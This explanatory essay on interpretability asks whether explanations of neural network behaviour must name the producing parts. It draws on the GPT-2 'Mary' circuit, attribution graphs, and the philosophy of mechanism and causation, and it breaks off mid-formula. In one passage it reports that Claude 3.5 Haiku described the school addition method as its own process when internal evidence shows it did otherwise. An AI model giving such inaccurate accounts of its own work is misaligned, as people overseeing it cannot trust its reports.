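# Must a mechanistic explanation of a neural network name the parts that produce its behaviour?

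## What does it mean to explain an output by the parts that produced it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by training on examples. Reading the weights gives little idea of what the program will do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding which of its parts acted on a given input and how they produced the output. Other explanations leave out the parts and describe the function or algorithm that the network computes, or the task or aim that its output serves. Whether an explanation has to name the parts is partly a question about networks and partly a much older question about what counts as an answer to "why?".

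GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One possible explanation of why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John" is that a handful of parts near the end of the network copied the name Mary to the output. Another is that the network follows the rule of outputting the name that has occurred only once. A third is that its task is to continue a text as a person would have, which here means naming the recipient of the drink. These explanations could all be true at once.

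### Aristotle's four causes

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted answers to the question "why?" into four kinds of cause. He tied causes so closely to that question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of a cause as a certain type of explanation. A bronze statue has all four kinds. Its material cause is the bronze, and its formal cause is the shape the bronze takes on in the mould. Its efficient cause is the source of the change from lump to statue, and its final cause is the finished statue, the purpose of the melting and pouring.

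Aristotle preferred to name the art of bronze-casting as the efficient cause of a bronze statue, though most people would name the sculptor who has mastered it. The art explains the steps that turn a piece of bronze into a statue, and the explanation doesn't have to mention the sculptor's private wishes. Aristotle's general formula, in Richard Hooker's translation on the University of Oregon's *Aristotle* page, is that "what produces is the cause of what is changed".

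Three of Aristotle's four kinds of cause carry over to a trained network. The producing cause, which Aristotle called the efficient cause, brings about an effect by acting through a connected series of steps. In a network, the candidates are the parts that were active while it processed the prompt. A formal description gives the function, algorithm or mathematical structure that the network realises, but not the parts that realise it. A goal-level description explains behaviour by the task or purpose it serves or the character it expresses. The material cause would be the chips and the electric charges in them, which matter little here. The analogy with Aristotle's causes is loose, because a statue's caster is separate from the bronze, while a network computes an answer with no separate maker at work.

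These descriptions can vary separately, because two models can do the same task with different parts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which works quite differently from GPT-2. It also names the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, but it does so by shifting the names one position forward and performing the key operations in its 39th layer.

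Most of Aristotle's predecessors recognised only material and efficient causes. On their view, an animal's front teeth grow sharp because of certain material processes, and it is a coincidence that sharp teeth are useful. Aristotle replied that teeth grow this way regularly, and that coincidence does not explain a regularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply offers purposes in nature as the best explanation of something otherwise unexplained, but does not prove that they exist. The dispute about networks tends to be the reverse. Few people doubt that the active parts can explain an output, but it is an open question whether anything else can explain it without them.

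### How a transformer computes the next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens next. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. The parts of the network read from the stream and add their results back to it, so it works as a communication channel between them, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) puts it.

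Two kinds of parts read from the stream and add to it: attention heads and MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron", a bank of simple units called neurons). GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention as moving it between positions. For example, an attention head at the last word of the prompt computes a vector called a query. Every position up to that point supplies a key, and the more closely a key matches the query, the more strongly the head "attends" to that position. The head then combines information from these positions in proportion to its attention and adds the result to the stream at its own position.

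Because every part adds to the stream, the end result is a sum. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write it out in full; leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to this:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Every term depends on the terms before it, so reading them one by one does not show everything each part contributed. A head in layer 3 may add nothing useful to the final vector directly but still determine what a head in layer 9 copies.

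From the final vector at the last position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the example sentence, researchers mostly track the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured this difference on 100,000 prompts of the same kind. The average was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the other in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

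A network's weights stay fixed after training. A prompt about Anna and Tom is processed with the same weights as any other prompt, but it produces different activations, the numerical values that the parts take while the network processes one input. To explain a single output by the parts that produced it, we therefore have to give their activations for that input as well as how they are connected.

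### Components, interventions and graphs

A component is any part of a network that one can single out and alter, such as a neuron, an attention head or a connection between two heads. Features are also components. A feature is a pattern of activation, often spread over many neurons, that tends to appear with one recognisable concept. Researchers look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

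A component is active if its value in the unaltered run, where no experimenter changes anything, differs from its resting value and is passed on to later parts. A feature's resting value is zero. An attention head almost never outputs exactly zero, so heads need a different baseline, such as their average output over comparable prompts, and the choice of baseline affects which heads count as active.

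A component can be active when a model fails without causing the failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts like the one about Mary and John, and counted an answer as right only if the first word the model generated was the right name. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object changing hands was "the keys", and on 19 of 255 when it was anything else. One feature, which an automatic labeller had tied to cryptographic keys, was active on the keys prompts and almost nowhere else, so it seemed a likely cause. But when the researchers removed its contribution and ran the 45 prompts again, the number of right answers went from three to two. The study is small and covers one layer, and other features may well have carried the same information, but it gives reason to be careful about inferring causes from activity.

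They ablated the feature. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting its value to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on a component's usual output as a kind of constant, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This kind of average keeps what the sentences have in common, for example that a head is passing on a name, and removes what varies, including the particular name.

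Activation patching is more selective. In the definition of Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, who trace the method to two papers from 2020, the experimenter runs the network on one prompt but replaces a component's output with the value it takes on another. The measure is the change in the network's output:

effect of a component = logit difference in the unaltered run − logit difference with the component patched

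A large positive effect means that the patched component was supporting the right name. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the replacement to chosen routes, such as the route from one head to the logits that passes through no other heads. All of these interventions establish dependence, meaning that the output would have been different had the component been different. They do not by themselves establish whether the component also produced the output.

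Patching tests one component or route at a time. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw the whole computation behind one output, as a diagram of the features active on one input and their estimated influence on one another and on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who work at the AI company Anthropic, first train a substitute for the network's MLP layers, built from features of which only about a hundred are active at any position. The substitute is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version picks the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they add correction terms that make up the difference exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns as they were on that prompt. Influence between features is then linear, and the arrow from feature s to feature t gets the weight

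A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) the strength of the connection under the frozen attention. The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its input. Even short prompts can yield millions of arrows, so a pruning step cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, at a cost of some 20% of the behaviour explained. In one of their cases the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths running from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letter of each word to features that favour "DAG".

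If s was silent, a(s) is zero, and so is the weight of every arrow from s. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the public software for the method, computes effects only for non-zero features. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show which information moved between positions, but not why the heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to cover this. The substitute may also reach the same outputs by different means than the original. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by perturbing features and comparing the results with the graph's predictions, and they report rough agreement with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the software, claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

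### A circuit for "Mary"

The task of completing the sentence about Mary and John is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out one task. Their circuit matches a simple procedure: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

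They found it by working backwards, using path patching to pick out first the few heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. In the forward direction, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream a signal that marks the position of the repeated name. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") read this signal and feed it into the queries of later heads, called name movers, which makes them attend less to John. The name movers attend to names and copy what they attend to. With John suppressed, most of their attention goes to Mary, and they raise the logit of "Mary". When the researchers patched the four inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted back towards John. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss this step, because the inhibition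 works by changing where other heads attend.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Besides those just described, it includes heads that help detect the repetition, heads that make the right name less likely, and backup heads that take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. If each head is counted separately at each position, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total. It retains 87% of the logit difference when the outputs of all other heads are replaced with their averages.

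The account also supported a prediction. If the network relies on repetition to tell John from Mary, mentioning Mary a second time should make it favour the wrong name more often. The share of prompts on which it did so rose from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the account. They did not study the MLP layers, although removing all of them after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference.

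The circuit became a standard test case, and much of the later work on it has counted against the original account. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the circuit's score depends on how the rest of the network is ablated. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that it recovers about 96% of the model's performance when the omitted heads are replaced with averages, but 64% when they are replaced with values from another prompt. Despite the circuit's good average score, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found prompts from the original task, some with romantic settings, on which its output is very different from the model's. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reported that the circuit outperforms the full model on variants in which both names occur twice. In the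 full model, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it concentrates on the subject, as the task requires. The circuit therefore gets its answers on these variants in a different way from the full model.

A circuit that accounts well for a model's correct answers may explain little about its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The model errs on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, so this difference barely affects an overall average. The researchers then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions. On fresh data, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Part of the missing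 influence came from the object in the sentence. Replacing the original object with "snack", only in the information that the restored heads fetched from that position, brought back the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

The network also contains more than one such circuit. Chen and colleagues searched for subnetworks that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections already found. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which only 96 were shared. Each picked the right name every time. They conclude that it is a mistake to speak of *the* mechanism behind the task. That seems right about what the network contains. It is less clear that both subnetworks contributed to the output in the unaltered run, because the search selected them for what they can do alone.

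Even when it is settled which heads produce a behaviour, the description of what each head does may not be. Haklay and colleagues rechecked a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work on the same task had described as attending to the previous word. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in 42% of cases.

### What "mechanistic" means, and three claims

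Work like this goes by the name "mechanistic", and the word has drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that explains how a network gets from input to output through causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations.
- The broad technical sense takes in any description of a model's internals, whether weights or activations.
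- In the narrow cultural sense, the word applies to whatever comes out of one particular research community, which formed around Chris Olah's work on circuits from 2020 on and drew in many people worried about the risks of AI.
- In the broad cultural sense it means all interpretability research.

Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" requires causal claims about internals. It excludes studies that look only at inputs and outputs, and those that only correlate activations with behaviour. Finding that a feature was active whenever the prompt mentioned keys would not qualify, but the ablation that followed would. Some researchers want to define the word even more narrowly, reserving it for a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early work in the field fails that test, and the 2022 circuit would seem to fail it too, given what it leaves out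 about the MLP layers. They also cite psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that contain causal mechanisms to Aristotle's other kinds. Those preferences are some evidence of what people find satisfying, but weaker evidence of what an explanation must contain.

On the strictest view, every explanation of a network's behaviour must name the parts that produced it. A single good explanation that names no parts would refute this view, and "it outputs the name that occurs only once" is an obvious candidate.

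A more modest claim requires only mechanistic explanations to name the parts that produced the output. This is plainly false in the broad cultural sense of "mechanistic", which includes studies that look only at inputs and outputs. It is nearly true by definition in the narrow technical sense, but a causal claim about a network's internals might concern a component that was inactive, or one that the output depended on but that did not produce it.

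The weakest claim is that whether an explanation must name parts depends on the question it answers. An explanation of why GPT-2 small went wrong on one prompt may need to name the components that were active on it, while an explanation of why the model generally prefers the name that occurs once may not. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain how to tell which questions require parts.

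## Why do some authors require the producing parts to be named?

The requirement comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, where it arose from objections to an older theory of explanation. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and earlier conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two standard counterexamples. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. In both cases the deduction works but starts from something that is not a cause. The philosophers called the new mechanists concluded that explanations must cite causes, and that explaining how a complex system works means saying what its parts do.

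### Describing a behaviour and explaining it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects the main definitions of a mechanism. Stuart Glennan gave arguably the first in 1996, defining a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms in 2000 as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to termination conditions". Both definitions make production part of what "mechanism" means, so a description of a behaviour that leaves out the parts that produce it does not describe a mechanism.

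A looser definition, which Glennan and others later adopted, requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are "responsible for" a phenomenon. It drops the requirement of regularity to include mechanisms that work only once. This matters for networks because the combination of features that produces a single output may never occur again.

Craver and David Kaplan call a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and what modulates them, but not the relevant causal structure inside. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* gives the classic example of the problem with such models. Saying that opium makes people sleep because it generally makes people sleep only repeats what needs explaining. To avoid this, Kaplan and Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement in 2011. Under this rule, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to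 components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

By this criterion, "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs only once" is a phenomenal model, since it doesn't mention anything inside the network. The procedure of finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other does better once we attach its steps to particular attention heads. The new mechanists can therefore answer the most obvious counterexample to the requirement by saying that the first statement sums up what the model does but doesn't explain why.

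But the reply applies only to some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constitutive explanations, which show how a system works inside, from etiological ones, which cite the causes that led up to an event. "The balloon expanded because the air in it got warmer" is etiological, and it explains the expansion without mentioning molecules. Similarly, "The model wrote 'Mary' because the prompt repeated 'John'" cites a cause in the prompt without mentioning attention heads. The finding that the model makes more errors when the prompt mentions Mary a second time supports this explanation. Kaplan and Craver's rule applies only to constitutive explanations, so they are not committed to the strictest claim, that every explanation of behaviour must name the producing parts.

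Naming some parts is not enough for a constitutive explanation either. The new mechanists distinguish a "how-possibly" model, which describes how parts could produce the phenomenon, from a "how-actually" model, which describes how they do produce it. They usually accept a "how-actually-enough" model, because how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

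GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and more than 36,000 neurons, and most of them presumably contribute little to its answer "Mary". In 2007 Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if it lies inside the system, changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. In a network, researchers can patch a head to see whether the output changes, and change the prompt to see whether the head's activity changes.

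The "keys" feature in GPT-2 small passes only half of this test, because changing the prompt switches it on but removing it hardly affects the model's failures.

Passing the mutual manipulability test is sufficient for belonging to a mechanism, but Craver discusses parts that seem relevant but fail it. A name mover head could be such a part, since backup heads may take over when an experimenter removes it. Critics raise a deeper problem. A behaving system consists of its active parts, so intervening on the whole also means intervening on the parts, and it is unclear what the second half of the test isolates. Many philosophers now treat mutual manipulability as, at best, evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, not as an account of what belonging is. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich suggested that a part belongs if it lies causally between the system's input and its output. This suits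 networks, where we can follow the paths from prompt to logits, but nearly every component lies on some path, so we still have to work out which ones matter.

### A definition for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn these ideas into a definition of the field. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

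- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the system around it, such as the program that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" fails, because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but fails this condition, as it gives no steps.
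- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

The third condition matters most, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain it by contrast with three other kinds of explanation. The table gives their examples, each with a version for the sentence about Mary and John.

| Kind of explanation | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example | Applied to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks | "Mary" is a more likely output when the prompt contains "John" twice |
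| Purpose-based | The heart exists to pump blood | The model's task is to continue the text as a person would |
| Law-based | The rod expands because all metals expand when heated | The model outputs whichever name occurs only once |
| Causal-mechanistic | Heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart, which lengthens the rod | Some heads mark the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and name movers copy "Mary" |

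Kaplan and Craver's rule requires some details of the mechanism, not a chain without gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sketches with black boxes and filler words as a normal stage of research. Taken literally, a requirement that the chain have no gaps would exclude the circuit for "Mary" and most early work in the field, just as the demand for a complete causal path from input to output does.

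The word "causal" is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite both Wesley Salmon and James Woodward in support of this condition, but Salmon and Woodward disagree about what causation is. Roughly, Salmon requires a connected process between cause and effect, while Woodward requires that intervening on the cause would change the effect. The new mechanists are divided in much the same way. A component could therefore count as a cause on one reading of the definition but not on the other.

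Ayonrinde and Jaburi's two papers differ on how widely the requirement applies. In the first, they use it to separate mechanistic interpretability from other approaches, which they say may be just as useful. This is the modest claim, that only explanations called mechanistic must name the producing parts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) comes close to the strictest claim, since it lists a causal-mechanistic character as essential to any valid scientific explanation. That is hard to square with the first paper, which treats accounts in terms of purposes and laws as explanations of other kinds.

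### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. If xᵢ stands for the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ for the activations that the explanation predicts there, the two conditions are:

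behavioural faithfulness: predicted output ≈ actual output

explanatory faithfulness: sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

The "Mary" circuit retains 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. On prompts that repeat both names, an explanation based on the isolated circuit would predict the answers correctly but misdescribe one step, because one head attends differently in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

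If two components always rise and fall together, an explanation can predict both correctly and still be wrong about which one the next layer uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require the explanation's causal structure, as well as its values, to match the network's at each stage. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to be far from the truth if it kept predicting the activations correctly and these responded to interventions as expected. They concede that current statistical tests may be much too weak to support that conclusion.

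This assumes that there is something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique, idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. The software researchers use to find features returns more or fewer depending on its settings, and there is no principled way to choose. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. If they are right, we can still require an explanation to name parts, but which parts it should name depends partly on what we want to know.

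### The same answers by different routes

The main argument for the requirement is that two systems can give the same answers in different ways. For example, two programs might both add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the sum in a table of 10,000 stored answers, while the other adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and adds the tens. They agree on every input, so we can't tell which is which from a description of their outputs.

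The table and the adder do differ in how they would respond to changes. Corrupting one entry in the table makes one answer wrong, but corrupting the adder's units sum for 6 + 9 makes the answers wrong for all hundred problems with those units digits in that order. The adder might also work on three-digit numbers, for which the table has no entries. To repair the program or predict how it will handle new inputs, we need to know whether it is the table or the adder.

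Something similar happens in a real language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out its last digit from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Later features combined the results into 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

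The school method is a good how-possibly explanation because it gives the right answer, but the graph indicates that the model didn't use it. The difference would matter to anyone who altered the model. Disabling the features for the last digit should leave the estimate of the size intact, whereas in the school method losing 6 + 9 means losing the carry too. The graph has the usual weakness of coming from an imperfect substitute for the network, but the model's own account is probably worse evidence of how it got the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models do not, in general, reliably describe the processes behind their outputs.

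This is a good argument for looking inside a network, but it doesn't quite establish that an explanation must name what we find there. "It estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately" distinguishes the two methods without mentioning any features. A mechanist would say that this sentence explains the answer only because researchers found features that correspond to it. That seems right, but then the requirement is that an explanation correspond to the parts, which it can do without naming them.

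Researchers may also be able to tell which of two routes a network uses from its behaviour alone. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can point to a particular algorithm. Three-digit problems, for example, would probably expose the lookup table. Naming parts also does not guarantee a correct explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanistic explanations of the same model that appeared valid. The mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one explanation was wrong.

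### An explanation that leaves nothing out

If an explanation must name the producing parts and leave no gaps, we can always provide one by writing down every step of the computation on a given input. For GPT-2 small, that would mean more than a hundred million multiplications for the last word of the prompt alone. The record would refer to real components, contain no gaps and match the network at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation", and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But hardly anyone who read it would understand the output better.

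They reply that a trace like this is typically not a good explanation, because explanations also have to compress. We understand a set of observations when we can use regularities in them to describe them more briefly and to predict new ones. A full trace of one run uses no such regularities. The compression also has to help people understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand.

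*Evaluating Explanations* makes part of this idea precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E "hard to vary" if no small edit would raise the value of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. If we measure complexity by length, the full trace fails. Many of its steps make no difference to which word comes out on top, so we could delete them and predict that word just as well with a shorter text.

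Kaplan and Craver gave a similar reply to the charge that they value detail for its own sake. According to Hochstein, they said that a model explains more when it identifies more of the *relevant* features of a mechanism, and that adding true details does not always help. Relevance and compression both rule out the full trace. But compression can also be a reason not to name parts, since the shortest accurate description may not mention any. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how much detail to keep also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe may need more precision than someone who only wants to steer it.

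Part of the trouble may be that philosophers use "explanation" for two things. On what Hochstein calls the ontic view, an explanation is a thing in the world, so a cut brake line explains a car crash whether or not anyone knows about it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is an answer that somebody gives to a question. If the computation itself is the explanation, it is already complete and there is nothing to compress. The demand for compression makes sense only for answers that people give one another, and only those explanations can name or fail to name anything.

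### Networks studied like organisms

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would point to the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

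Kästner and Crook argue for naming parts because doing so allows this kind of prediction. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so we need to know how it works to predict how it will behave in new situations. The CLIP case only partly supports them, because the neurons explain the mistake but a test with a paper label is enough to reveal it.

They do not think every explanation has to be like this. They say simpler methods are enough to explain some individual decisions, and a full mechanistic study may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. Such a study also doesn't have to describe every weight. Their main example is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, which spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. The researchers who found it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Early units detect simple line-like patterns, later ones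 build these into lines and early curves, and the last ones combine the results into curves.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the same circuit to illustrate three steps familiar from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a task into smaller operations, localisation assigns these operations to parts of the system, and recomposition builds a working model from the findings. To recompose the curve circuit, researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. Rabiza takes this as evidence that the decomposition was accurate. By the mechanists' own argument, though, similar responses show only that the circuit could work this way, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from tracing the connections in the original network.

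Rabiza also considers whether networks are mechanisms at all. A strict mechanist could demand structural details at every level, down to the hardware. But a network's neurons are usually not physical objects. They are numbers in matrix calculations, which different machines can carry out in different ways. Rabiza answers first that accounts of networks are "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical details on purpose. Those details usually don't affect what the network decides, though they can if, for instance, a self-driving car's processor is too slow. Rabiza also answers that networks are functional mechanisms, whose parts have the purpose of manipulating numbers according to rules. This brings purpose back into the account of what a mechanism is, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation by purpose as a rival to mechanistic explanation.

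## Can a part produce an output that does not depend on it?

The new mechanists want an explanation to name the parts that produced a behaviour, but ablation and patching test whether the behaviour depends on a part. A behaviour usually depends on the parts that produced it, but not when something else would have produced it without them. *How Effects Depend on Their Causes* gives the example of pressing a button to stop a lift at your floor. Another person also wants it to stop there, but sees you press the button and doesn't bother. Your press stopped the lift, but it would have stopped anyway because the other person would have pressed the button.

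Philosophers call this pre-emption. Either of two routes could have led to the effect, but only one operated, and it kept the other from operating. In overdetermination, both routes operate, as when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have shattered it on its own.

### Production and dependence

Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argued that the word "cause" covers two different relations. An event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. An event produces another if it helps to generate it or bring it about. Hall holds that three principles are true of production:

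- Locality: a continuous series of intermediate causes, in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the causal structure of a process is fixed by what the process itself is like, together with the laws of nature, and not by what else is going on around it.
- Transitivity: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.

Dependence need not obey any of them. For example, suppose heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because the forest would otherwise have burned down in May, but the rain did not produce the fire. Similarly, a network's output can depend on a part that is silent or suppresses other parts, even though that part does not produce the output.

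Intrinsicness explains why your press counts as a cause of the lift's stopping. Your press would clearly be a cause if nobody else were waiting. The signal from the button to the motor is the same when someone is standing behind you, so your press is a cause then too.

Hall draws such cases as diagrams of "neurons", though he says the name is merely picturesque. In one diagram, neurons a and c fire together. Neuron c makes d fire, and d makes e fire. Neuron c also stops b from firing. If c had not fired, a would have made b fire, and b would have made e fire anyway.

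David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causation as dependence, tried to save it by considering intermediate events. On his rule, an event is a cause of an effect if the effect, or one of its causes, depends on that event. In Hall's diagram, e depends on d, because c has already blocked the other route, and d depends on c, so c counts as a cause of e. But the rule makes all causation transitive, which can give odd results.

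Hall says he is much more confident of the distinction between production and dependence than of his own analysis of production. Some philosophers prefer a single account that combines the two relations. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens gave such an account in 2018, defining an event's actual cause in terms of both.

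### Processes and interventions

Salmon requires the process connecting cause and effect to carry something along. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch as it drives on. The car's shadow changes shape when it crosses a stone but returns to normal afterwards, so the shadow is not a causal process, even if it moves steadily. In a later version of the theory, a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum passes from cause to effect.

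On Woodward's interventionist theory, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change that can reach the effect only through the cause. Researchers can express such relations in equations. *Three Concepts of Causation* (2007) explains that these equations describe the results of hypothetical interventions as well as correlations. For example, a model of a field can give the number of eelworms there would be if the farmer had used more fumigant.

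Woodward's theory suits neural networks well, because a network already consists of variables and equations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that we know the network's causal model with complete certainty and can intervene on it as often as we like. Salmon's theory is harder to apply, since it isn't obvious what one activation would transfer to another.

Pre-emption refutes the simpler view that a part is a cause if and only if removing it changes the result, but it doesn't refute Woodward's view. He allows an experimenter to hold other variables fixed while intervening on one, and if we stop the other person from pressing the button, whether the lift stops depends on you. Kistler (2025) concludes in *Metaphysics of Causation* that no existing theory completely reduces causation to something else, but that some help to distinguish useful kinds of cause,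 such as total, direct and actual causes.

### Two small networks

Two toy networks illustrate this with numbers. In both, an input x = 1 leads to two parts, A1 and A2, which feed an output B. Removing a part means setting its value to zero. The function relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The redundant network has the same structure as the example of Suzy and Billy's bottle. A1 and A2 are both 1, and B outputs their sum, capped at 1. In the backup network, which matches the lift example, A1 copies x and A2 supplies whatever A1 fails to.

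| | Redundant network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for A2 | A2 = x | A2 = relu(x − A1) |
| Rule for B | B = min(1, A1 + A2) | B = A1 + A2 |
| A2 in the unaltered run | 1 | 0 |
| B in the unaltered run | 1 | 1 |
| B without A1 | 1 | 1 |
| B without A2 | 1 | 1 |
| B without either | 0 | 0 |

The last four rows are the same for both networks, so an experimenter who removes parts and looks only at B can't tell the networks apart. But in the unaltered run, A2 helps produce B in the redundant network and is inactive in the backup network, where A1 alone produces B.

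McGrath and colleagues use two measures that help here. Written so that a positive number means A1 was supporting the output, they are:

total effect of A1 = B in the unaltered run − B with A1 removed and A2 recomputed

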